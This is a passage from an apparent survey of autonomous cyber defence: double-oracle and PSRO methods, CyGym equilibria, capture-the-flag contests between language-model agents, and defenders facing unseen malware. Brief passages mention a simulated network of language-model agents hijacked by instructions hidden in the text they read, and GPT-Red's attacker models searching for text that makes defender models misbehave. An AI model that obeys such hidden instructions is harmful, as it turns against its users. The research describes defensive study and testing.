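The learned form of the double-oracle method is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each strategy in the pool is a complete policy, usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains each new policy as an approximate best response to the opponent's mixture, which stays fixed during training, so the learner no longer has to adapt to a changing opponent. The payoffs come from simulation. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, methods inspired by PSRO have beaten human experts at the video game StarCraft.

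The equilibrium of a small pool can still be a poor guide to what to learn next, because it reflects only the policies found so far. Some versions of PSRO therefore mix other policies from the pool into training, including ones the current equilibrium never uses.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, apply the double-oracle method to network defence. Finding best responses takes a lot of computation, so they speed up learning with potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy. They also use several learning methods to propose responses in each round. A defence then has to withstand the attacks found by all of these methods, and one method may find a weakness that another misses.

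*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a conference poster, reports results for a method of this kind from the defence company BAE Systems. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender's exploitability, which Miles calculates from the attacker's gain alone, fell from 39.52 to −12.50. If the payoffs are in the game's usual points, the starting figure equals about four steps of disruption to the operational server.

By definition, a best response does at least as well as the attacker's existing strategy, so true exploitability cannot be negative. The −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already in the pool. That is encouraging for the defender, but it also shows that the training did not find the best attack. In PrimAITE, where a genetic algorithm searched for attacks, exploitability fell from 0.019 to 0.0036. The poster does not give the number of runs used for any of these figures.

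### An equilibrium in CyGym

Lanier and Vorobeychik used the double-oracle method with learned responses for their Volt Typhoon scenario in CyGym. The network has ten Windows servers, three of which are domain controllers, the machines that manage logins for all the others. Two-fifths of the servers are compromised at the start. The table shows how three defenders did against the equilibrium attacker. The preset defender scans every seven days and resets the whole network every thirty.

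| Defender | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| No defence | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Preset schedule | −442.2 | 840 |

The equilibrium defender has the best payoff, yet the attacker earns more against it than against no defence. This is possible because CyGym is not a zero-sum game, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The defender earns points for the work its machines complete and loses points for scans and resets. The preset schedule hinders the attacker most, but it destroys so much work that the defender would score higher by doing nothing.

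Much of the attacker's payoff comes from the machines it holds at the start. Even an attacker that did nothing received a payoff of 971 against the equilibrium defender. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of the work, the equilibrium defender scanned less often. When defensive actions reduced its reward enough, it stopped defending altogether. How sensible an equilibrium is therefore depends on the rewards, and it may leave the network insecure.

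These comparisons show that the method beats simple alternatives, but not whether it beats a defender trained in the ordinary way against a good scripted attacker.

### Larger networks and the cost of simulation

The search for a best response slows down as the network grows, because almost every action must be directed at a specific machine. MetaDOAR, a method Lanier and Vorobeychik introduced in 2026, trains a small neural network to select the machines that matter most at each step, and the policy may act only on those. The number of machines selected grows slowly, from one in a network of 10 to three in a network of 1,000 and four in a network of 10,000.

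Skipping the other machines can mean missing the best action. Suppose that this never reduces the long-run value of a single decision by more than $\Delta$. The total loss over the whole game is then at most:

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With MetaDOAR's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $100\,\Delta$, so even small mistakes could add up. The proof also assumes exact values for every action, which a learned program does not have.

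MetaDOAR had a higher average payoff per machine than the six other methods at all five network sizes tested, from 10 to 10,000 machines. But this figure averages the attacker's and the defender's payoffs, so it can rise because attacks become more successful. It also rests on only two training runs per method. The experiment shows that the double-oracle method can run on a network of 10,000 machines, but not that it makes the network safer.

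Estimating the payoffs is a separate expense. Each new policy has to play against every opponent in the pool, and each pairing needs several episodes because the results vary by chance. With 21 policies on each side there are 441 pairings, and at four episodes per pairing that makes 1,764 episodes. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only some of the pairings and predict the rest with a model trained on all earlier results. They usually simulate the pairing with the highest score:

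$$\alpha(i,j) = \tilde{p}_i\,\tilde{q}_j\,\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde{p}_i$ and $\tilde{q}_j$ are roughly the probabilities of defender policy $i$ and attacker policy $j$ at equilibrium, and $\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$ is the model's uncertainty about the payoff.

An error in an entry affects the expected loss more when that pairing is more likely. In the final equilibrium of the worked example, D1 meets A3 with probability 2/3 × 5/6, or 0.56, so an error of one host in that entry shifts the expected loss by 0.56 hosts if the mixtures stay the same. D2 meets A2 with probability 1/3 × 1/6, so the same error there shifts the loss by only 0.06 hosts. The method also occasionally simulates a random pairing, in case its estimate of the equilibrium is wrong.

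Lanier and colleagues first tested this on invented games, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the exploitability after twelve rounds. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a small army among several battlefields.

| Method | Episodes simulated | First game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings chosen by the score | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Pairings chosen at random, no prediction model | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
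| Every pairing | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In the first game, the method used a third of the episodes and did at least as well as full simulation, though its small lead could be due to chance. In Colonel Blotto, it lost some accuracy. The first game's equilibrium uses only two policies per side, so just 80 of the 441 pairings in the full game can affect whether either side would gain by switching policies. Colonel Blotto's equilibrium uses twelve per side, so 360 pairings matter. The savings on a real network would depend on how many different strategies good attackers and defenders need, which nobody knows in advance.

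The tests on cyber simulators were much smaller. One used CyGym with six policies per side. Another, with seven policies per side, used a network of language-model agents that an attacker takes over by hiding instructions in the text they read. In both, most of the payoffs were already available, and the method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more pairing. The exploitability measure covered only the policies already in these pools, so it doesn't show how the defenders would do against a newly trained attacker. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, every method that simulated any extra pairings did equally well.

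### When to strike and when to respond

Hammar and Stadler's 2023 study simplifies the game enough to analyse it mathematically. The attacker decides only when to begin an intrusion and when to stop it, and follows a script in between. The defender has a fixed series of responses, from the least disruptive to a complete block on outside access, and decides when to use each one. The attacker can see everything the defender sees, including alerts, so the defender has to prepare for an opponent that knows more than it does.

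Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategies in this game use thresholds. Roughly, the defender takes its next action once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a certain level.

That estimate depends on the attacker's strategy as well as on the alerts. Suppose a burst of alerts is nine times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. If the probability of an intrusion was 10% before the burst, the burst raises it to 50%. If it was only 1%, the burst raises it to about 8%. A defender trained against one attacker can therefore misjudge the same alerts when it faces an attacker with different timing.

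They search for strategies for both sides using fictitious self-play, in which each side learns to respond to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. This average changes more slowly than the latest policy, which reduces the kind of cycling seen in their earlier experiment. They report that their version outperforms an existing algorithm on this problem.

*Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) computes an equilibrium for each decision. In an extended version of CybORG, the method estimates the payoff of each combination of attacker and defender actions in the current situation, finds an equilibrium of the small game those payoffs define, and trains both policies towards it. The stated aim is policies that are "theoretically stable against all adversaries".

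### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker does. In the worked example, a defender that plays D1 two-thirds of the time loses at most 4.33 hosts on average to A1, A2, A3 or any mixture of them. A defender trained against a single script has no such guarantee. One that always plays D1 because it trained only against A1 will lose six hosts to A2.

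The equilibrium mixture does worse than a specialist defender when the attacker is weak or predictable. Against an attacker that always uses A1, the mixture loses three hosts, while always playing D1 loses two. An organisation that is confident about how its attackers behave might reasonably prefer the specialist.

The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a single intrusion can still do more damage. It also depends on the attacker not knowing which defence was randomly chosen. If the game is not zero-sum, as in CyGym, the guarantee is only that the attacker cannot improve its own payoff by switching strategies. An attacker that cared more about causing harm than about its own payoff might still make the defender worse off.

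With learned policies, even this holds only approximately, because the payoffs are estimates and the best responses are only the best that training found. Bighashdel and colleagues mention a name for the result, a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody has found a better response with the computing power available. The search also produces a capable attacking program, which someone could misuse.

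More training cannot extend the guarantee to attacks that the simulator does not contain. The attacker in Hammar and Stadler's timing game can choose when to attack, but not how. In CyGym, even a surprise exploit comes from a list fixed in advance. On a real network, as in capture-the-flag contests on running services, an opponent can use a flaw that is not on any list. The even mix of D1 and D2 correctly solved the game with two attacks, but the guaranteed limit of 3.5 hosts no longer held once the attacker had a third attack.

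## How do machines perform in attack-and-defence capture-the-flag contests?

Attack-and-defence capture-the-flag contests use real running software, so an attacker is not limited to the flaws listed in a simulator. Machines first played such a contest without human help in 2016. Since 2025, researchers have also entered agents in which a language model reads the output of each command and chooses the next one. In the published matches, these agents rarely stole a flag, and most wins depended on which team kept its own services running.

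### A round and its score

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) give a full set of rules for these contests in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. Each team receives an identical copy of a service with security flaws, such as a web application. The machine that runs it holds a user flag, which an intruder can read with an ordinary user's access, and a root flag, which requires root access.

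Each team has an attacking agent and a defending agent. The defender has full control of its machine and tries to find and repair (patch) the flaws in it. It may not change passwords, touch the flags or block all incoming connections. The attacker may not guess passwords by brute force or flood the service with traffic.

Every 60 seconds, a checking program tests whether each service is reachable, works properly and still holds its flags.

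| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Own service passes every check in the round | +13 |
| Own service is down or only partly working | −5 |
| Own flag is missing or altered | −10 |
| Team steals the rival's user flag | +100 |
| Team steals the rival's root flag | +200 |

A match lasts 20 minutes, but a team that captures all its rival's root flags wins at once. Each flag counts only once.

A team scores 18 points less per round when its service is broken, because it doesn't earn the 13 points for a working service and loses another 5. Suppose a match has one service and 20 checks, and a single flaw lets the rival steal the user flag but not the root flag.

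| What the defender does | Own service points | Rival's flag points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the flaw, and the rival finds it | 260 | 100 | 160 |
| Patches the flaw without an outage | 260 | 0 | 260 |
| Patches the flaw, but the service fails 6 checks | 152 | 0 | 152 |
| Patches the flaw after 5 checks, and the service fails the other 15 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

A patch that breaks the service for six minutes is slightly worse than losing the flag. If the rival has only a 30% chance of finding the flaw, leaving it open loses 30 points on average, so a patch that fails even two checks is worse, because it loses 36. This comparison doesn't apply to a flaw that leads to root access, which can lose the whole match.

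These trade-offs depend on how the organisers award points, much as a simulated defender's behaviour depends on its reward. In a 15-minute format on the training site Hack The Box, full uptime earns 200 points and the two flags together earn 300, so an outage affects the score less than a complete break-in.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014 to encourage systems that could find and repair software flaws by themselves. In the qualifying round in June 2015, 28 teams had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, and together they found flaws in 99 of them. Seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where their machines played for eleven hours with no human help.

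The machines received previously unseen compiled programs without the source code. They had to find flaws, prove them with working attacks and produce repaired versions that still ran well. They sent their attacks and repaired programs to a referee system, which ran them, rather than attacking each other directly as players in an ordinary contest do. The programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with far fewer functions than a normal one, which made them easier to analyse.

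The score for each program in each round was the product of three numbers:

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program stopped working properly or slowed down.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals whose copies the team broke into.

Because the scores for availability, defence and attack were multiplied, a program that scored zero for availability earned nothing, however well the team attacked. A patch that kept every attacker out but halved availability earned no more than leaving the flaw open, since 0.5 × 2 equals 1 × 1.

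Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then played against human teams in the main contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention that hosted the final, and finished last of 15. Its opponents were among the best teams in the world, so the result doesn't show how it would compare with ordinary security staff.

The 2016 systems relied mainly on program analysis. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, a blog post by the software company Jamf, lists fuzzing, symbolic execution and automated patching among their methods. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find those that make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead the program down a particular path. Fuzzing is fast but can get stuck at a check that only one rare input passes, and symbolic execution can work out that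 input. The system with the highest attack score combined the two methods.

### Finding and patching without an opponent

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, still had teams find and patch flaws, but they no longer attacked each other's systems. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of them written for the contest. A patch earned up to 6 points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to 2, because a patch saves developers more work. The organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all teams, so one team's proof could still expose a weakness in another team's patch.

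Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the runner-up scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. The second- and third-placed systems scored well early and then largely stopped, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system ran out of memory and never recovered. An autonomous defender on a working network would also have to survive ordinary faults like these, which a 100-step simulation does not test.

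### Attack against defence with language models

For *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches in Hack The Box's 15-minute format. Every team used the CAI software and the Claude Sonnet 4 model. Each team's defender had the root password for its own machine, while its attacker received only the rival's network address. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI.

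With two teams per match, there were 46 results for each role.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept full uptime | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When a patch alone counted as success, defenders did better than attackers (p = 0.019), but the advantage disappeared when the service also had to stay up. Defending agents often broke the service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

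Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but there are too few results to settle the question. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates between attack and defence with full uptime runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', so either side could have a large advantage. The two roles are also hard to compare. A defender counted as successful after fixing one flaw, even if others remained, and the strictest measure gave it credit when the attacker failed to find a way in. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so they were not fully autonomous.

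Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, usually because neither team captured a flag or lost any uptime. The paper credits three of the eleven wins to captured flags. But in two of those three, both teams had captured a user flag, and the team with better uptime won. Successful attacks therefore decided only one match in 23. In another match, one team captured a user flag for 100 points but lost 100 points through downtime, so it drew with a team that had captured nothing.

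The 20-minute matches in CAIBench were similarly indecisive. Alias Robotics' model, alias1, played one match against GPT-5 and one against Claude Sonnet 4 on each of ten machines. It won five matches, lost six and drew nine. Match records show few captured flags and frequent outages. The company built the machines, the agent software and one of the two models in every match, so outside replication would be especially useful.

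CAIBench also compares complete agent products on two of the easiest machines. It reports that CAI with alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. This exaggerates the lead, because it uses CAI's best scores from four matches, while each rival played only one. Averaged over the four matches, CAI took 69.6% of the points. The products used different models and different software, so the comparison cannot show which accounts for the gap.

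All the models in these matches date from 2025. The results say little about how the much stronger models of late 2026 would play.

### Do jeopardy contests still tell good players apart?

Most tests of language models use the jeopardy format, in which nobody attacks the player. In a separate paper also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), again from Alias Robotics, argue that this format no longer measures security skill. The puzzles are static and have fixed answers, they say, so a good agent can solve nearly all of them and the ranking then depends on speed and computing power. They want attack-and-defence contests to become the standard, because opponents adapt and services have to stay up.

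The paper supports this with CAI's results at five events in 2025. CAI captured 41 of 45 flags at Neurogrid, a contest for AI teams, and won the $50,000 prize. At a contest on industrial systems, it reached 10,000 points about ten minutes before the fastest human team, then finished sixth after its operators paused it. At the largest event, it captured 30 of 77 flags in three hours before its operators stopped it. These results are strong, but they do not justify the paper's claim that the format is "a solved game", since the paper concedes that roughly the last 5% of challenges resisted automation.

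Results from other groups have since strengthened the argument. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, so no agent could have seen the solutions. The best autonomous agent used about $96 in model fees and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It was one of twelve combinations of agent and model, so a team that had to choose one in advance might have done worse. In a live student contest in November 2025, the system described in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) finished first with 215 points, against 205 for the best human team.

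Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, went back to challenges that people with AI assistance had generally struggled with in an earlier study. Agents using models from early 2026 solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), players widely report a jump in AI performance around January and February 2026. That year's DEF CON qualifier banned teams that were fully or mainly autonomous and required the rest to declare how much AI they used.

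Some contests were still hard enough in 2026 to separate strong players from weaker ones. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten realistic challenges and gave credit for partial progress. The best model completed only 35% of the steps on average, and the models did worst where they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long sequence. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams, so many of the strongest human players were using them.

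The argument therefore holds for student-level contests and standard collections of puzzles, where the best agents now match or beat most people. It did not yet hold for the hardest events in the first half of 2026, though newer models may have changed that. Switching to attack-and-defence contests would not automatically solve the problem, because about half the matches in 2025 ended in a draw, which does not separate stronger players from weaker ones well.

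### Attacks with and without a live defender

A cyber range is a practice network of real or virtual machines, larger than the single services in most contests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), also largely from Alias Robotics, measured how much a live defender changes the result on such a network. An attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour on each of two networks, first undefended and then with defending agents in different positions.

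| Defence | Flags stolen, 6 machines | Flags stolen, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine did little to stop the attacker, which went around it through another machine with the same flaw. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attacker completely. On the larger network of 30 machines, they did so by setting every machine's firewall to refuse traffic, which made every server unreachable. The experiment counted stolen flags but not uptime. Under contest rules, those defenders would have failed every check from then on, so the result of zero stolen flags on that network is not evidence of a useful defence.

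The researchers also used two professional training networks, where the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. On the first, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On the second, a defender using Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model from the same company detected the attacker ten times faster there, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

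Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that conventional cyber ranges have no active defender. A high score on one shows that a model can find a way through a network when nobody responds. It does not show whether a defender would notice the model in time, whether the model could recover after losing a machine, or how well it would do if it had to avoid detection. It also does not show how much a successful defence would disrupt the network's users.

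*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* fills only part of this gap, because only one model attacked the defended networks and the defenders had time to prepare on the professional ones. A fuller answer would need a test in which the newest models attack and defend the same network, with a score for uptime.

### Testing models is not training them

Unlike the policies trained in CybORG, the language models in these contests did not learn from one match to the next. An agent could react to what it saw during a match, but its underlying model stayed the same.

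Researchers do train language models against each other by reinforcement learning, but to attack and defend the models themselves rather than services on a network. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and several defending models train at the same time. The attacker looks for text that makes a defender misbehave, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker then looks for new attacks. Training stayed stable, and the defenders also became more robust in tests that were not part of the training. *ACEA* (2026) lists five other methods that train an attacker and a defender together, all with the language model as the target.

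Other projects come closer to the contest but leave out part of it. In *RvB* (2026), one agent attacks a running system and another writes patches, which must pass tests to check that the software still works. The system becomes more secure from round to round, but neither agent's model is trained. Tang and colleagues mention CTF-DOJO, a platform that collects records of agents solving challenges for developers to train models on. Models can learn attack skills from these records, which involve no live opponent.

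As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning in a full attack-and-defence contest, with running services, patches and uptime checks. Laboratories may have done this without publishing it. Cost could be one reason. The 23 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran cost $194 in model fees, or about $8.40 each. At that price, the 30,000 episodes that ACDZero needed to learn CAGE Challenge 4 would cost about $250,000, and they would take more than ten months if played one after another at 15 minutes each. A language model might need far fewer matches because its earlier training covers a good deal about security, and many matches could run in parallel. The reward would have to include uptime, or the defender could learn to block all traffic, as the defenders on the 30-machine network did.

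## Can a trained defender stop malware it has never met?

A trained defender can stop some malware it was not trained on if the malware sets off familiar alarms and one of the defender's existing responses works against it. It is much less reliable against techniques that were missing from its training.

| What is new | Example | What the defender faces |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Rewritten malware that no longer matches its signature but behaves as before | Familiar alarms in a familiar order |
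| The order of steps | An intruder that pauses or takes another route | Familiar alarms in an unfamiliar order |
| The technique | An exploit that most sensors miss, or malware that survives a restore | Alarms, or silences, that never accompanied an attack in training |
| The network | A new machine, or a change of addresses | Familiar attacks in unfamiliar places |

Researchers use words such as "unseen" and "zero-day" for all of these. Most of their experiments test a new attack script in a simulator, where no malicious program runs. The two studies below that ran real malware used the same six existing programs.

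### Why familiar behaviour helps

In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender receives only alarm bits, not the attacker's code. If a new exploit sets off the same alarm on the same machine as an old one, the defender gets the same input and responds the same way, whereas a signature written for the old exploit would need an update.

A new order of steps is harder, but the defender may still cope. It chooses each action based on the current alarms, so it does not need to have seen the whole attack before. It could fail, though, if it has also learned patterns specific to one script, such as which server the attacker always tries next.

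Training gives no such help with a new technique. PPO and DQN adjust a policy only for situations that occur in the game. The neural network still produces an action for any other input, but training has not tested whether that action works. The set of actions available to the defender may not even include the right response.

### Real malware on small devices

In *RL and Fingerprinting to Select Moving Target Defense Mechanisms for Zero-day Attacks*, Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022) infected a radio sensor that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They used three programs that steal data or give an outsider remote control, two rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence) and one ransomware program.

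The defender had four countermeasures. It could change the device's network address, which cuts off remote control, or clean up the shared system libraries that rootkits tamper with. Against ransomware, it could disguise the real files or create dummy files for the ransomware to encrypt. The researchers assumed that at least one countermeasure would work against each malware program.

The defender learned as follows:

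1. A monitor recorded 46 measures of the device's activity, such as system calls and memory use, over five seconds.
2. An anomaly detector, trained only on the healthy device, judged whether this activity was normal.
3. If it was not, a DQN agent chose a countermeasure and waited two minutes.
4. The detector checked again. The agent earned +1 if the device now looked normal and −1 if it did not.

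The researchers call the attacks zero-days because the agent started with no knowledge of the malware. But it then practised on the same six programs used to test it, so the results show only that it can learn a response by trial and error. They don't show that it can respond correctly the first time it meets a new program.

The detector flagged three of the programs only 5% to 7% of the time, hardly more often than it wrongly flagged the healthy device (5%). One of them, the rootkit Beurk, ran without doing any harm, so there was little behaviour to detect. The agent chose the right countermeasure for Beurk only 15% of the time. When the researchers supplied correct rewards by hand, this rose to 67%.

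*CyberForce* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) extended the system to ten newer Raspberry Pis. Each device trained its own agent, and a server regularly combined the agents' neural networks into one. This allowed a test that came closer to meeting new malware. The researchers withheld one malicious program from every device during training, then measured how often the shared agent chose a correct countermeasure for it. They ran the test with 10 and with 20 agents.

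| Program | Type | 2022 study, program seen in training | Withheld from all 10 agents | Withheld from all 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Tick | Remote control | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Jakoritar | Remote control | 77% | 100% | 0% |
| Dataleak | Data theft | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Beurk | Rootkit | 15% | 94% | 0% |
| Bdvl | Rootkit | 93% | 95% | 0% |
| Ransomware_PoC | Ransomware | 97% | 33% | 81% |

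Averaging the networks of 10 agents produced a shared agent that handled five of the six withheld programs. In each of those five cases, it had trained on a related program that needed the same countermeasure. Averaging the networks of 20 agents produced one that handled only two. With two other ways of combining the networks, the group of 10 handled only The Tick. Most of the figures are close to 0% or 100% because the agent makes nearly the same choice every time it encounters a given program. Each column therefore amounts to about six successes or failures, too few to give a dependable success rate.

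The ransomware was unrelated to the other programs. Two of the four countermeasures work against it, so choosing at random would succeed half the time. The agent did worse than that in one test and better in the other.

Feng and colleagues also withheld whole malware families from some agents' training. When seven of the ten agents trained without any remote-control or data-theft malware, the shared agent's accuracy against Jakoritar fell almost to zero, even though the other three had trained on it. This is at best weak evidence that a learned response carries over to a new member of a known family, and it gives no reason to expect success against a new family.

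Detection worked better than response. The improved detector flagged each of the six programs at least 99% of the time, although it had trained only on healthy devices. It also wrongly flagged 0.46% of normal activity. If it checked every five-second window, it would raise about 80 false alarms per device per day.

It was much worse at detecting whether a countermeasure had worked. For four of the six programs, it almost always classified the device as normal after a wrong countermeasure. Under the study's reward rule, the agent would then earn a reward for a useless action. This is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy of over 98% when every agent had encountered all six programs.

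Learning on the spot is also slow. The shared agent needed about 400 episodes per device to reach 96% accuracy, compared with 1,300 for a single agent. At two minutes per countermeasure, 400 live episodes would take more than 13 hours, and ransomware could encrypt a device long before then.

### New attackers that use known steps

The simplest way to test a defender against a new order of steps is to train it against one scripted attacker and test it against another. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) does this with the two attackers from CAGE Challenge 2. A defender trained only against Meander averaged −15.9 against B-line, and one trained only against B-line averaged −20.8 against Meander. Each step of disruption loses the defender 10 points, so the defenders allowed at most about two such steps per episode on average. Both coped with the unfamiliar script, but the two scripts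 use the same few actions and target the same server.

Small changes in timing can matter more. King and colleagues made "sleepy" versions of both attackers, which did nothing on about half of their turns. The worst result came from CardiffUni's winning entry, which picked the wrong specialist against the slower Meander and lost about 21 times as many points as before. A graph-based agent with a single policy for both attackers did about as well as before against the slower Meander and lost half as many points as before to the slower B-line.

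An attacker that learns is a harder test. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers against CardiffUni's entry and a version of KEEP. One group of attackers could use only the original actions of Challenge 2, so any advantage had to come from using them differently. Against CardiffUni's entry, the learned attacker disrupted the operational server in 66% of all steps, while B-line and Meander never disrupted it. KEEP prevented all disruption, but its average score fell to −42.1 against the learned attacker, compared with −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander.

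A defender's record against B-line and Meander is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker that takes the same steps in a new order. The test is severe, though, because each attacker had trained against the defender it then faced.

### Attackers that gain new techniques

Potteiger and colleagues then gave the attacker two actions the defenders had never encountered. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects only 10% of the time, instead of 95%.

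The difference in stealth compounds over an intrusion. The attacker needs four exploits to get from its foothold to the operational server. If detections are independent, the defender's chance of missing all four is $0.05^4$, or one in 160,000, for the ordinary exploit and $0.9^4$, or 66%, for the stealthy one.

The researchers trained the attackers using a behaviour tree, a branching plan that divides a task into stages. The attacker earned points for each stage it completed: flooding at least three machines (if it had that action), reaching the enterprise servers, reaching the operational server and disrupting it. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker disrupted that server, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

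| Attacker's new actions | Against CardiffUni's entry | Against KEEP | Against KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy exploit | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

KEEP had prevented all disruption, but against the new techniques it allowed disruption for much of the game. Its average score against the attacker with both actions was −894.1.

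Retraining KEEP against the new attacker together with B-line and Meander almost eliminated the problem, raising its score against the attacker with both actions to −39.7. It became slightly worse against the two old scripts, losing between 2 and 10 more points per episode. CardiffUni's entry could not easily be retrained this way because of its hand-written selection rule.

Retraining can help against a technique only after somebody has identified it, added it to the simulator and taught it to an attacker. The first organisation to meet the technique would still have the old defender. The retrained KEEP also faced the same attacker in training and in testing, so a newly trained attacker might find another way past it.

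The damage a new technique does in tests also depends on how well the attacker learns to use it. When trained with the game's ordinary reward instead of the behaviour tree, the attacker with both new actions disrupted the server in only 24% of steps against CardiffUni's entry and 15% against KEEP.

### Networks the defender has not seen

A defender that reads the network as a fixed list of machines can fail even when the attacker is unchanged, because it may restore the wrong machine after an administrator renumbers the list. King and colleagues tested this in Challenge 2 by shuffling the machines. A version of their agent that relied on a fixed order then scored −1,951, about the same as an agent that chose actions at random. The scores of two graph agents that ignore the order changed by less than 2%.

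They also trained agents on a single random network in Yawning Titan and tested each on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a machine.

| Agent | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph agent without a summary of the whole network | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph agent with a summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

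The graph agents did better at every size, although by very little in one case. After training on 40 machines, the graph agent with a summary remained nearly perfect on networks of up to 50, but on much larger networks its score fell faster than the simpler graph agent's. In Challenge 2, adding or removing one machine generally made little difference to the graph agents, but both struggled when the researchers added eight user machines.

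Another approach is to have a fixed rule, rather than the neural network, choose the machine. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, built an agent with only five options, such as "re-image the most compromised host". The rule uses the alarms to find a machine that fits the description, so the list of options stays the same however many machines there are.

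They trained one such agent for Challenge 4 and used copies of it in all five defended areas, which differ in size. It averaged −2,048 points, compared with −2,825 for a team of ordinary PPO agents and −6,650 for no defence. The agent had trained in those same areas, so the result shows that one policy can defend networks of different sizes, but not that it can defend a network it hasn't trained on. It lost about ten times as many points as KEEP did in the contest.

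A defender can look better than it is on a larger network if the attacker's script does not suit that network. On a version of Challenge 2 with 1,000 machines, the defender in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* averaged −50.8 against B-line but only −2.4 against Meander. Meander works through each subnet in full, so the size of the network may have hindered it more than the defender did. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) partly addresses this with several new attackers that have different targets and a generator that varies subnet size.

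Attacking agents have the same weakness. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained attackers on five sets of network addresses and tested them on a sixth, leaving everything else unchanged. Some methods designed to adapt worked partially on the new addresses but still did significantly worse. Agents based on language models succeeded most often, although they sometimes got stuck repeating an action.

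### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

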